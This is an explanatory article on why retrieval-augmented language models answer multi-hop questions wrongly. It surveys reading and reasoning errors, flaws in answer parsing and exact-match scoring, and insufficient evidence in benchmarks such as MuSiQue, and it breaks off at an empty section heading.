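# Why Language Models Given the Right Passages Still Answer Wrongly

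## What can go wrong between the right passage and the right answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a document collection or the web for passages related to a question and adds them to a language model's input, and the model writes an answer from them. Companies use RAG to answer questions from documents the model never saw in training and to reduce made-up facts. Even when the search finds a passage that contains the answer, the model's answer can still be wrong, or at least count as wrong.

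Marking an answer wrong gives little clue to the cause. The model may have missed the sentence that mattered, relied on something it learned in training, or worked out the right answer and then submitted a different one. Sometimes the model was right and the scoring software failed to recognise the answer.

### From the search to the score

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the method its name. Their system had two parts. A retriever turned the question, and each of 21 million hundred-word chunks of Wikipedia, into a list of numbers, and picked the few chunks whose numbers best matched the question's. A generator, which was a language model, took the question together with one chunk and assigned probabilities to possible answers. The system did this for each retrieved chunk and added up the results, giving more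 weight to chunks that matched the question better:

P(answer | question) ≈ Σ P(chunk | question) × P(answer | question, chunk)

Later systems typically drop the weighted sum and put all the top-ranked passages into the input at once. The language model that answers from them is called the reader. It often writes out some steps, its reasoning trace, before giving a short submitted answer, which is the part that is scored. The reader can also draw on knowledge stored in the model during training, which Lewis and colleagues called parametric memory to distinguish it from the document index.

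Early RAG systems usually searched once per question (*ITER*, 2026), while a search agent searches repeatedly. In *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the model writes some reasoning and then a search query between two markers. Software detects the markers, runs the search and pastes the results into the text, and the model continues from there. If the model produces neither a query nor an answer, the software inserts a line telling it to rethink. The loop ends when the model writes an answer between a different pair of markers or reaches its action limit.

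Agents are also given written instructions, which they can fail to follow. For example, the prompt in *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) tells the model to search over many turns, answer only from the retrieved documents, and finish with an answer and a confidence figure in a fixed layout.

### One question, link by link

Take an invented question: in which city did the architect of the Varnholm Library die? It is a two-hop question, because answering it takes two facts from two passages. Suppose the search returns these three:

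- Passage A: Marta Lindqvist designed the Varnholm Library, which opened in 1931. Oskar Brandt built it.
- Passage B: Marta Lindqvist ran an architecture practice in Oslo for thirty years. She died in Gothenburg in 1957.
- Passage C: Oskar Brandt, a master builder, died in Bergen in 1949.

When all goes well, the model takes Lindqvist's name from passage A and her place of death from passage B, joins the two facts, writes down the steps and answers "Gothenburg". Software extracts that word from the response, compares it with the reference answer, which is also "Gothenburg", and gives a score of 1.

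An answer can go wrong because the passages lack the needed information. If the search misses passage B, for example, the input doesn't show where Lindqvist died. Even when the search finds the right document, the answer may be missing, because RAG systems cut documents into chunks. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a RAG system modeled on those used in industry and sorted its mistakes into 16 types in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*. They asked the system which platform the firm Sunrise Holidays introduced in April 2019. The retrieved chunk came from the right document but began just after the sentence that named an online booking platform, and the model replied that the platform was "not specified".

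Even with passage B in the input, the model can take the wrong fact from it. It might write that Lindqvist died in Oslo, a city that appears in the passage next to the right name. Parametric memory can also interfere. A model trained on text that credits the library to another architect may look for information about that person's death instead.

A model can find the right facts and still combine them wrongly. It might correctly note that Lindqvist designed the library and that Brandt died in Bergen, then treat both as facts about one person. It can also make mistakes when comparing facts. Leung and colleagues describe a response in which a model, asked which of two companies changed its board earlier, placed December 2021 before October 2021.

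A trace can also go wrong even if none of its steps is false. Suppose the model writes that Lindqvist designed the library, that she ran a practice in Oslo, and that the answer is therefore Oslo. The passages support both facts, but the facts establish where she worked, which is not what the question asks. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026) call a trace locally sound if the evidence and the earlier steps support every step, and globally sufficient if it addresses what the question asks and establishes the submitted answer. The Oslo trace is locally sound but not globally sufficient.

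A model can produce a reasoning trace without errors and still give an answer that contradicts it. For example, it can write "Lindqvist died in Gothenburg" as its last step and then submit "Bergen".

Errors can also arise after the model has answered, in the software that extracts and scores the answer. If the instructions call for an answer between markers and the model writes "She died in Gothenburg" without them, the software may find nothing and pass an empty answer to the scorer. Even if the software extracts the answer correctly, the scorer can mark a correct answer wrong. Suppose the model answers "Göteborg", the Swedish name for the city, and the reference answer is "Gothenburg". Exact match, which gives a 1 only when the two answers are identical after minor tidying, gives it a 0. So does token F1, which measures how many words the two answers share. A list of aliases, or other accepted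 names, fixes this, and some datasets supply one.

### Two meanings of "extracting the answer"

Researchers use the word "extract" for two different steps in this chain. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, reports that models of up to 7 billion parameters (a rough measure of size) usually fail to extract the answer from a passage that contains it. Jin and colleagues use "extracted final answer" to mean the text that software takes out of the model's response. It would be clearer to call the model's step "evidence extraction" and the software's step "output parsing".

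Confusing errors in evidence extraction with errors in parsing or scoring makes scores hard to interpret, because researchers normally have to measure extraction through a parser and a scoring rule. Pandey's 7-billion-parameter model scored 14.6% by exact match on questions it could not answer without passages. When Pandey also counted wordy and partly matching answers as right, the score rose to about 21%. Most of the failures remained after that correction, but a fair part of the measured gap came from the form of the answers.

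### Correct, faithful, supported by the trace

Three properties of an answer are also easy to confuse.

An answer is correct if it matches the facts. Experiments measure whether it matches a reference answer, which is usually but not always the same thing.

An answer is faithful to the evidence if the passages support it and the model got it from them. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a citation as faithful when the cited document is among those retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. In the paper's example, a model that knows Germany's capital from training answers "Berlin" and then cites a document that happens to agree but played no part in the answer. Readers can't distinguish such a citation from a faithful one by looking at the output alone. In the paper's experiment, as many as 57% of citations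 were added after the fact in this way. Some other researchers use "faithful" more loosely, requiring support but not a causal effect.

An answer has the support of the trace if the written steps, taken as premises, lead to it. The steps need not be true.

Any one of the three can hold without the other two. In the table, the true answer and the reference answer are both always Gothenburg, and the passages are the ones above unless noted.

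| Property that holds alone | What the trace contains | Submitted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Brandt was the architect, and he died in Bergen | Gothenburg, from parametric memory |
| Faithful to the evidence | Lindqvist worked in Oslo | Malmö, taken from a passage B that wrongly places her death there |
| Supported by the trace | Brandt was the architect, and he died in Bergen | Bergen |

These mismatches occur in real responses, though not equally often. Chu and colleagues had people label 2,598 responses from three open models, after screeners had confirmed that the passages settled the answer to each question. In 28 responses, the answer was correct but the trace either addressed the wrong subject or failed to establish the answer. In another 199, about two in five of all the wrong answers, the answer was wrong but did follow from a trace on the right subject. Such a trace can be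 orderly but rest on a premise that the passages do not support, like the idea that Brandt was the architect.

A correct answer is weak evidence that a model used its passages, because it may have answered from memory. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the 2020 system of Lewis and colleagues correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. One check is to ask the same questions without the passages. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, gives the example of two systems that both score 0.60 with passages, but without them one scores 0.10 and the other 0.50. The passages add 0.50 to the first system's score and only 0.10 to the second's. Looking at citations can't replace this check, because an answer can be correct even when its citations don't support it, as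 *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) notes.

### The datasets behind the experiments

Much of the evidence comes from four public datasets. They differ in their gold labels (the information the makers attached to each question), so the links a researcher can inspect also differ.

For *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) had crowd workers write 112,779 questions, most of them two-hop, about Wikipedia paragraphs. Each question is labelled with its answer, the two gold paragraphs, and the sentences that establish the answer. In one common set-up, the model gets the gold paragraphs shuffled with eight distractors, which are similar paragraphs that do not belong to the question.

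*Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduces 2WikiMultiHopQA, a dataset of 192,606 questions generated from templates using Wikipedia and the fact database Wikidata. Each question is labeled with its answer, the supporting sentences, and the chain of facts that leads to the answer. For a question about an earl's paternal grandfather, the chain has two facts, who the earl's father was and who that man's father was.

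Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) built *MuSiQue*, a dataset of about 25,000 questions of two to four hops, by linking single-hop questions so that the answer to one is needed in the next. The labels include every sub-question, its answer and its supporting paragraph, and each question comes with 20 paragraphs, according to *ConRAG* (2026). The final answers have official aliases, and *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) scores exact match against them. A larger version of the dataset adds questions that cannot be answered from the supplied paragraphs.

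The questions in *Natural Questions* are real searches, not questions designed to need several hops. Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues had annotators look at a Wikipedia page for each query and mark a long answer (usually a paragraph), a short answer (a name, a date, yes or no), or neither. When four experts checked a sample of the annotators' short answers, they judged 16% wrong and another 33% correct but open to debate.

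Multi-hop datasets also contain questions that a model can answer without joining facts. Trivedi and colleagues point to a HotpotQA question about the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. The model is meant to identify Kurt Vonnegut first, but the supplied paragraphs mention only one person known for a satirical novel, so it can find the book without working out who the author is. They also note that if a model gets each hop right with probability *p*, independently, it completes *k* hops with probability at most *p*^*k*. At 0.9 per hop, that is 81% for two hops and 66% for four. A model that can guess the last hop without the earlier ones avoids this decline, so its score is weak evidence that it can join facts. MuSiQue's makers filtered out questions that allow such shortcuts.

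### Where researchers put the blame

Researchers disagree about which link causes most of the errors. Part of the disagreement comes from the models they test. Pandey, working with small models, concludes that the bottleneck is the use of passages and not the quality of the search. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, found that the larger models of the time did very well when the passages held enough information, and often gave wrong answers when they did not. Six explanations are in play:

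- The scoring explanation is that many of the "wrong" answers are right, and that software lost them in parsing or failed to match them to the reference.
- The evidence explanation is that the passages, even ones labelled gold, often lack sufficient context, meaning enough information for a definite answer.
- On the reading explanation, the answer is there in the text and the model misses it.
- On the memory explanation, a fact stored in training overrides what the passages contain, an error that Leung and colleagues list as "parametric overreliance".
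- The reasoning-chain explanation puts the fault in the steps between the facts and the conclusion, where, as Ling, Xu and Sun (2026), in *THOR*, argue, models drift away from the question and early mistakes build up.
- The final-step explanation is that the model's own trace establishes the right answer and the model submits a different one.

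## Scoring as the cause: output parsing, aliases and dates

If scoring software marks right answers wrong, a researcher who counts the errors will blame the passages or the model for failures that never happened. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, had people re-mark the answers that twelve systems gave to 301 questions from Natural Questions. One system, OpenAI's 2022 model InstructGPT, worked without passages and tended to answer in long statements. It scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by the human marks.

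### The SQuAD routine

Many experiments score answers with code written for SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset from 2016 whose answers are short stretches of Wikipedia text. Hugging Face's *compute score* contains the official script. The script rewrites both the model's answer and the reference answer in four steps, in this order:

1. Turn every letter into lower case.
2. Delete punctuation marks, without leaving a space in their place.
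3. Delete the words "a", "an" and "the".
4. Collapse runs of spaces into one and trim the ends.

Exact match (EM) compares the two rewritten strings as wholes. For token F1, the script splits both strings into words, or tokens, at the spaces, counts the words they share, and computes:

precision = shared words / words in the answer

recall = shared words / words in the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

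If the answer and the reference share no words, F1 is 0. When a dataset has several references, the script compares the answer with each and keeps the best score. A question with no submitted answer gets 0.

This worked tolerably when systems copied their answers out of a passage, because the answer and the reference then tended to have the same wording. Models that write their own answers cause more trouble. Here are some results from running the routine by hand:

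| Reference | Submitted answer | Answer after rewriting | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 18, 2022 | 18 May 2022 | 18 may 2022 | 0 | 1 |
| May 18, 2022 | 2022-05-18 | 20220518 | 0 | 0 |
| May 18, 2022 | May 19, 2022 | may 19 2022 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Gothenburg | She died in Gothenburg | she died in gothenburg | 0 | 0.40 |
| Gothenburg | Not Gothenburg | not gothenburg | 0 | 0.67 |
| Hepatitis A | Hepatitis | hepatitis | 1 | 1 |
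| 1.5 million | 15 million | 15 million | 1 | 1 |

F1 ignores word order, so "18 May 2022" gets a full score when the reference is "May 18, 2022". The same date written as digits with hyphens scores zero, because removing the hyphens joins the digits into one token that isn't in the reference. The wrong date, "May 19, 2022", scores higher because it shares two of its three words with the reference. Similarly, when the reference is "Gothenburg", the wrong answer "Not Gothenburg" scores higher than a correct full sentence because it is shorter.

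In the last two rows, the routine erases a real difference. Step 3 removes the "A" in "Hepatitis A" as an article, and step 2 deletes the decimal point in "1.5 million". If the reference is just "A", as it might be for a blood group, the routine deletes all of it, and an empty answer gets an exact match. The routine can also be too strict in small ways. It deletes only the punctuation marks on a standard American keyboard, so "O'Brien" with a straight apostrophe doesn't match "O’Brien" with a curly one.

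In practice, most scoring errors seem to be correct answers marked wrong. *Encyclopedic VQA* (2023), a dataset of questions about pictures with one reference answer each, compares exact match with human judgement. The two agreed in only 68% of cases, even with some extra tolerance for numbers, and in every disagreement exact match rejected an answer that a person would accept. Developers who use exact match as a training reward train the model against the same strict standard.

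### Dates, units and levels of detail

Converting all dates to one format before comparing them handles "2022-05-18", but not 03/04/2021, which is 3 April to most British readers and March 4 to most Americans. The passage the date came from often shows which is meant, but a scorer normally has only the two short answers. *Conversational Question Answering on Heterogeneous Sources* (Christmann, Saha Roy and Weikum, 2022) gives "11 June 1969", "11-06-1969" and "June 11, 1969" as three ways of writing one answer. A date converter with American settings would turn "11-06-1969" into 6 November, and the scorer would reject it.

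The alternative is to list the acceptable formats. *IfQA* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) is a dataset of questions about imagined situations, such as when the Tokyo Olympics would have started without Covid-19. About one answer in seven is a date. Each date has two reference answers, one in the format used in the passage and one in the style of "May 18, 2022". The paper calls the second style ISO 8601, but that international standard writes the date as 2022-05-18. A model that followed the standard would usually match neither reference.

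It isn't possible to list every way of writing a number with a unit either. Yu and colleagues point out that "5 billion" is also "5,000 million" and "5,000,000 thousand", but they accept only the unit that appears in the passage, so a correct answer in another unit counts as wrong. Other scorers ignore units. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) describes a number comparison for maths word problems that removes dollar signs, percent signs and units like "kg" and "miles". This is fairly safe for word problems, where the question usually fixes the unit, but riskier for questions about documents, because it treats 5 kg as equal to 5 miles and a rise of 5% as equal to a rise of 5.

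Exact match also rejects correct answers that are more or less specific than those the dataset lists. Kamalloo and colleagues give the question of when the 50th star was added to the American flag, for which both "1960" and "July 4, 1960" are right. They also accept both "Camping World Stadium" and "Orlando, Florida" as the place where the Citrus Bowl is held.

But a scorer can't accept every level of detail, because some questions ask for a specific one. In *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization*, Singh, Yadav and Blanco (2026) had a separate language model sort GPT-4.1-mini's mistakes on the multi-hop dataset MuSiQue, then write advice on the most common kinds. The first piece of advice is about answers that aren't specific enough, such as giving "Oxygen" instead of "O" as the chemical symbol of element 8, or naming Cambridge's county when asked for its district. Strict scoring probably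 doesn't explain this category, since a strong model rechecked every answer that failed exact match.

### Finding the answer in the response

The software has to find the submitted answer before it can make any of these comparisons. *PetriBench* (2026), a reasoning benchmark, uses a simple version of the usual method. It prompts the model to finish with a line beginning "Final Answer:", and the parser looks for that phrase followed by a whole number or by "true" or "false". If the phrase is missing, the parser takes the last such value anywhere in the response. If it finds no value, the response counts as wrong.

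Answers that are names or phrases need more cleaning up than numbers. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a parser that takes the first non-empty line after a prefix such as "The answer is". It then removes conversational openings like "Based on the provided information", and after that quotation marks, brackets, articles and final full stops.

Small differences between parsers can change a score substantially. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, had the model Qwen3-8B answer 1,319 school maths problems once, saved the responses, and scored the same text with three parsers. Taking the last number in the response gave a score of 90.37%. Taking the number after a required marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule that looked for certain phrases gave 54.59%. The two better rules are only 2.5 points apart, so using a bad parser without checking it is a greater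 danger than choosing the wrong one of two good parsers. A parser for names would make different mistakes, but the problem is not specific to maths.

A response can also be cut off before it reaches the answer, because whoever runs the model limits the response's length in tokens (words or pieces of words). When Verma varied the limit from 8 tokens to 1,024, the same model's accuracy went from 0.08% to 93.18%. At 256 tokens, 59.2% of the responses were cut off and accuracy was 51.55%. Models that reason at length before answering are more likely to be cut off. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-8B used all 256 tokens for reasoning and wrote no answer. It still scored 8.4%, presumably because the parser picked up some correct numbers from the unfinished reasoning. On a multi-hop question, a fallback rule could just as easily pick up a wrong answer. If a response about the Varnholm Library stops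 after the first hop, the last name mentioned is the architect's, and the software would record "Lindqvist" as the answer to a question about a city.

Parsing failures are more common with some models than others, which distorts comparisons. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives failure rates for a pattern-based parser on multiple-choice tests. On one science test, the parser failed on 97.6% of responses from the smallest EuroLLM model, with 1.7 billion parameters, and on none from the 9-billion version. Larger models don't always have fewer failures, though. On GPQA, a harder test, the parser failed on 21.2% of responses from the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model and on 4.9% from the 8-billion one. In *ABCD* (2026), most models produced the expected answer phrase over 95% of the time, but two DeepSeek models did so only about 70–80% of the time. *ABCD* had fallback rules for the remaining responses.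 A benchmark without such rules would have marked many of those two models' responses wrong simply for lacking the phrase.

A badly formatted answer can arguably be counted as a real error. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), the parser failed on 97.99% of Gemma-3-4B-It's Korean responses and 13.33% of its English ones, although the instruction was the same. The paper counts these failures as wrong answers because following an instruction in Korean is part of what a Korean test should measure. A second run with a better Korean parser suggested that parsing was not the main reason models ranked differently in the two languages. A missing marker is a real fault if another program will read the output. But it is weak evidence of whether the model understood a passage, so a study of reading errors should count it separately.

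Some scorers avoid parsing by checking whether the reference appears anywhere in the response. This accepts "She died in Gothenburg" when the reference is "Gothenburg". The Python package llmp has a function that accepts a match in either direction, so the reference may also contain the response. The function matches "not Paris" with "Paris". Because it compares letters rather than whole words, it also matches "Niger" with "Nigeria" and "Oman" with "Roman Empire". Requiring whole words prevents the "Niger" and "Oman" errors, but it still accepts "not Paris", as well as a response that names three cities when only one is right. Laddha and colleagues faced a similar problem when parsing verdicts, since the word "incorrect" contains "correct".

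### Lists of other names

Alias lists are the standard way to make scoring accept both "Göteborg" and "Gothenburg". Writing them by hand is slow, so Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021), in *What's in a Name?*, tested an automatic method. They looked up each reference answer in Freebase, a large database of facts, and added every other name recorded there. For "Sun Life Stadium", this added "Joe Robbie Stadium", "Land Shark Stadium" and several more. The method raised the average number of accepted answers per Natural Questions item from 1.74 to 13.04.

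Rescoring an existing system with the longer lists raised its exact match from 34.9% to 36.4% on Natural Questions and from 18.9% to 19.6% on SQuAD. The score rose more, from 49.9% to 54.7%, on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions whose answers are nearly all named things. That larger gain came from using a ready-made list of Wikipedia aliases, and Freebase names alone gave about half the gain. Adding accepted answers can never lower a score, so the gains alone don't show that the newly accepted answers were correct. Si and colleagues checked 50 of these answers from each dataset and judged 145 of the 150 to be correct.

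They also used the aliases in training. Their reader learned from passages that contained the reference answer, so adding aliases gave it more passages to learn from. Under the original, stricter scoring, the retrained reader improved by about a point on Natural Questions, hardly changed on TriviaQA, and got slightly worse on SQuAD. When they checked 50 of the newly added training passages for SQuAD, 16 were wrong, compared with one of 50 for Natural Questions.

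Some of the mistakes show why a list of names isn't enough. Two names, like "O" and "Oxygen", can be interchangeable in some questions and not in others. For a SQuAD question about which French city a torch relay started in, the database listed "France" as another name for "Paris". For a question whose answer was "3", the alias "III" led to a passage about a plant classification called APG III. For a question about the semi-official nickname of Everton football club, the reference answer is "the people's club", but the alias list added "Everton F.C.", which is a correct name for the club but not the nickname.

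Alias databases also lack entries for many answers. Freebase had aliases for 72% of the reference answers in Natural Questions but only 32% in SQuAD. Kamalloo and colleagues note that numbers and common phrases are unlikely to have entries in such a database.

More recent scorers use the same idea with other sources. Yu and colleagues cautiously add just one name, the title of the Wikipedia page about the thing named. Huang and colleagues add every name listed for it in Wikidata, the database linked to Wikipedia, including abbreviations, translations and spellings in other scripts. They accept an answer if any of these names appears in it as a whole word or phrase.

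Christmann and colleagues' scorer converts the model's answer into a database entry and compares entries, so "Ned Stark" and "Eddard Stark" count as the same character. The scorer first looks for an exact match between the answer and the names mentioned in the retrieved evidence. If there is none, it takes the name that can be reached with the fewest single-character changes, with no limit on the number of changes.

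This fallback would correctly turn "Göteborg" into "Gothenburg" when applied to the three invented passages about the Varnholm Library. But if the model answered "Hamburg", which appears in none of the passages, the closest name would also be "Gothenburg", and the scorer would mark the answer right.

### What people find when they check rejected answers

The best way to measure the scoring problem is to have people read the answers that the software rejected. Si and colleagues mention a 2020 competition in which annotators rated nearly a third of the non-matching answers as definitely or possibly correct.

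In the larger study by Kamalloo and colleagues, two of the researchers judged 1,490 different answers without knowing which system had produced them. They could search the web for evidence, and a third person settled the 202 cases where they disagreed. The re-marking raised the scores of all twelve systems, by 24 points on average. Of the ten that retrieved passages, the one that copied its answers from the text gained least, at 12.9 points. Most of the others gained between 15 and 22.

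The study sorted the 493 answers that people accepted but exact match rejected. About half (50.3%) meant the same as the reference in different words, such as "B. R. Ambedkar" for "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar". Another 20.6% answered questions with many possible answers, such as one asking for nature reserves in the Philippines, for which the dataset listed only six. Another 15.0% differed from the reference in level of detail. In about 14%, the question was ambiguous or the reference was wrong. An alias list would help with some of the first group but do little for the rest.

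Exact match also put the systems in the wrong order. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.23 with the human ranking, and F1's had a correlation of 0.37, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On an older set of questions whose references were flexible text patterns instead of fixed strings, the automatic ranking matched the human one except for two versions of InstructGPT, though the scores were still about 10 points too low on average.

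These results are from 2023, and a newer audit found something very different. Huang and colleagues tested models with 7 to 14 billion parameters from five families on 22,267 factual questions without passages. To study confident mistakes, they took 500 answers that the scorer had rejected although the model had given them an average probability of at least 0.95. Two annotators found that 493 were plainly wrong. Of the other seven, three differed from the reference in their level of detail, such as "Woodstock" instead of "Blenheim Palace" for Churchill's birthplace. Two used a name missing from the alias list, and two were parsing errors.

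The share of rejected answers that were actually right, calculated from the 2023 figures, was 67% for the version of InstructGPT that scored 12.6% and 24% for the system that copied from passages. In the 2026 audit, it was at most 1.4%.

The difference may come from the scoring and the questions, not necessarily from better models. Huang and colleagues asked for only the name of the thing, stripped out the filler, and compared what was left with a long list of aliases. Many of their questions were also generated from database entries, which leaves less room for ambiguity than real Google searches do. They checked only very confident answers, so the 1.4% may not hold for rejected answers in general. Still, the audit suggests that careful automatic scoring can avoid most false rejections, at least for short factual answers.

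### What looser scoring lets in

Lenient scoring can also accept wrong answers, which an audit of rejected answers can't detect. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for building agents from small models, cleans up short answers much as the SQuAD routine does and looks for an exact match. If that fails, it accepts an answer that is within two single-character changes of the reference. This allows for spelling mistakes, but it also makes "Iran" match "Iraq" and May 19, 2022 match May 18, 2022. In the invented passages, Lindqvist died in 1957 and Brandt in 1949, and those years are two changes apart. If the question were about the year the architect died, a model that confused her with the builder would get full marks.

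Such a scorer hides the errors that a study of multi-hop questions is meant to find. The wrong answers in these studies tend to be other names and dates from the same passages, and a wrong date can look very much like the right one. A second language model can compare answers by meaning, which string rules can't do, but it also makes errors of its own.

Lenient scoring also leaves most of the failures in place. If a model answers "Bergen" and the correct answer is a different city, accepting more aliases won't make it right. In the 2023 study, human graders were about as generous as they could reasonably be, and the best retrieval systems were still wrong on 27% of the questions. Most of the failures of Pandey's 7-billion-parameter model also remained after lenient rescoring.

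## Evidence as the cause: passages that do not settle the question

A gold label only records which passage the dataset's makers linked to the answer. It doesn't guarantee that a reader can work out the answer from that passage, and in MuSiQue often nobody could. *PRISM* (2025), which presents a system that uses language models to choose passages, examines 181 MuSiQue questions whose submitted answers did not exactly match the reference. The paper nevertheless attributes over half of these errors to the model that answered, because the system had found all the gold passages in about 53% of the cases.

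### What counts as enough information

Joren and colleagues (ICLR 2025) treat sufficiency as a property of a question and its passages. The passages are sufficient if and only if some answer is "a plausible answer to the question Q given the information in C", where C stands for the passages. "Plausible" means the right kind of answer, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. Incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory passages are insufficient.

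*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, by two members of the team (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), gives the example of a question asking which famous laboratory had the room 404 that gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage explaining that a mistyped address can cause a 404 error is on topic but insufficient. A passage that places the room at CERN is sufficient, whether or not the story about the room is true.

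Older checks test whether the passages entail a known answer, meaning that they establish it as the answer to the question. These checks need a reference answer, which nobody has when a real user asks a question. Passages that entail an answer are always sufficient, but passages can be sufficient without entailing the reference answer. For example, if two people share a name, the passages may describe one of them while the reference answer is about the other.

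For multi-hop questions, the reader may combine facts but not invent a connection between them. "Bob's mother was born in New York" does not settle where Bob was born. The passages would settle it if they also stated that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

Passages can also be ambiguous. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't settle which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. If another sentence says Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, the passages become sufficient, since no train runs from Texas to France.

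Joren and colleagues are more lenient when the question is ambiguous. They ask what sport Mia plays, and supply one passage about a Mia from New York who plays basketball and another about a Mia from California who plays volleyball. They call this sufficient because the passages give an answer whichever Mia is meant. A model that answers "basketball" will still be marked wrong if the reference answer is "volleyball", even though neither the question nor the passages indicate which is expected. Chu and colleagues used a stricter rule when they screened questions for their study of reasoning traces. The evidence had to support a single answer, and the reference answer had to match it.

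### Why finding the answer string is not enough

Joren and colleagues wanted to label thousands of cases, so they tested whether a language model could do the labelling. People first labelled 115 deliberately difficult pairs of questions and passages. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched 93.0% of these labels when given instructions and one worked example, and 87.0% without the example.

A rule that takes much less compute is to call the passages sufficient if they contain the reference answer. It agreed with only 80.9% of the labels, even though it uses the answer. The published precision and recall imply that it accepted 7 insufficient cases and rejected 15 sufficient ones, while Gemini made 4 mistakes of each kind.

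The rule accepts too much because a passage can contain the answer string without stating the fact. A passage saying that a museum in Gothenburg keeps Marta Lindqvist's drawings contains her name and the right city, but does not say where she died. Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026) measured this effect on 6,404 hops from MuSiQue in *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*. The retrieved passages contained the expected answer for 59.8% of hops, but GPT-4.1-mini, which did not see the expected answer, judged only 49.1% answerable. The true gap is probably a little smaller, because the model was too strict in 12 of the 16 cases where people disagreed with it.

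The rule also rejects passages that answer the question in different words. Rashtchian and Juan mention a question about how many food allergens must appear on labels in the United States, where the evidence is a table listing all nine. A reader can count the rows, but a search for "nine" may find nothing. In *One Fact, Many Places* (2026), a study of long documents with images, only 112 of 208 questions had the answer string on the pages that held the evidence.

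### How many benchmark questions fail inspection

Joren and colleagues had Gemini rate a sample of 500 MuSiQue questions and found that 55.4% had insufficient context. MuSiQue supplies the paragraphs with each question, so a failed search can't explain this. The team cut the passages off at 6,000 tokens, but allowing 10,000 made practically no difference. On HotpotQA, Gemini rated the context sufficient for only about 44% of questions, but there the team ran its own search, which may have missed gold passages.

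Those figures depend on a model's judgement. Chu and colleagues had people do the screening. Two screeners independently read 1,300 questions with their full passages and reference answers, and a third settled the disagreements. They kept 866 questions and excluded 434. The examples in this table are invented, using the question about where the library's architect died:

| Reason for exclusion | Questions | What it would look like |
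|---|---|---|
| Missing link between facts | 165 | Nothing shows that the "M. Lindqvist" who designed the library is the Marta Lindqvist who died in Gothenburg |
| Ambiguous or badly posed question | 155 | There are two Varnholm Libraries, and the question could mean either |
| Missing fact | 65 | No passage says where she died |
| Wrong reference answer | 34 | The passages say Gothenburg and the reference is "Oslo" |
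| Several or conflicting answers | 15 | One passage says Gothenburg and another says Malmö |

Only 245 of the exclusions are strictly about the evidence. The other 189 concern the question or the reference answer. Some of the ambiguous questions may also have had poor passages, because the screeners recorded only one reason per question and ambiguity took priority.

The defects are concentrated in MuSiQue. The screeners kept only 255 of its 600 questions, compared with 278 of 300 from 2WikiMultiHopQA and 333 of 400 from HotpotQA. They excluded 57.5% of MuSiQue questions, close to the 55.4% from Gemini, although the human figure also includes questions with wrong reference answers. The two screeners also agreed least on MuSiQue, where they gave the same judgment on 86% of questions.

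Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025) ran into the same problem in *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*. They collected 1,440 responses from six models to questions from the same three datasets, then dropped 360 because the answer was missing from the context. They attributed the missing answers to "dataset artifacts" and gave no further breakdown.

MuSiQue does so badly partly because its questions take several hops, and one bad hop spoils the whole question. Mo and colleagues looked at 3,275 hops for which the search had found the gold paragraph and judged 18.3% of them unanswerable from the retrieved text. If defects fell on hops independently at that rate, they would affect 33% of two-hop questions and 55% of four-hop ones. Many of the sub-questions also began as database entries such as "Green, performer". The paragraph for such a question can easily fail to state the answer outright, or the title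 in the question can belong to several works.

Mo and colleagues call a hop an "extraction failure" when the gold passage is present but the fact is not, so the term does not refer to a model misreading the text. Their experiments suggest that these failures are real gaps in the evidence. When the gold passage was missing, retrieving more candidates and re-ranking them raised accuracy by 25.3 percentage points. When the passage was present but the fact was not, further searching lowered accuracy by 0.5 points. The paper's headline figure, that such gaps make up 47% of deficient hops, is less secure because it relies on a loose test of whether the gold passage is present. Requiring the gold paragraph for that specific hop cuts the number of gaps from 1,749 to 598, which is under a fifth of the unanswerable hops.

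*ConRAG* used a narrower check and found fewer defects. At least one link in the gold chain was not supported by any document in 312 of 2,066 MuSiQue questions and 95 of 6,785 2WikiMultiHopQA questions. Dropping the 312 questions raised all of the system's MuSiQue scores.

Researchers can build cleaner questions. *REALHOP* (2026) reworks MuSiQue items with invented names and newly written evidence, and human reviewers accepted 98 of the 100 they checked.

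Gold labels can also be wrong because they leave out passages that contain the answer. Mo and colleagues found 468 hops that were answerable even though the search had missed the gold paragraph. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) examines such cases in conversational datasets. With one strong retriever, 41% of these cases relied on a document that the dataset listed as a distractor for the same question. A researcher who trusts the labels would conclude that the model answered from memory or got lucky.

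### Strict and lenient readers

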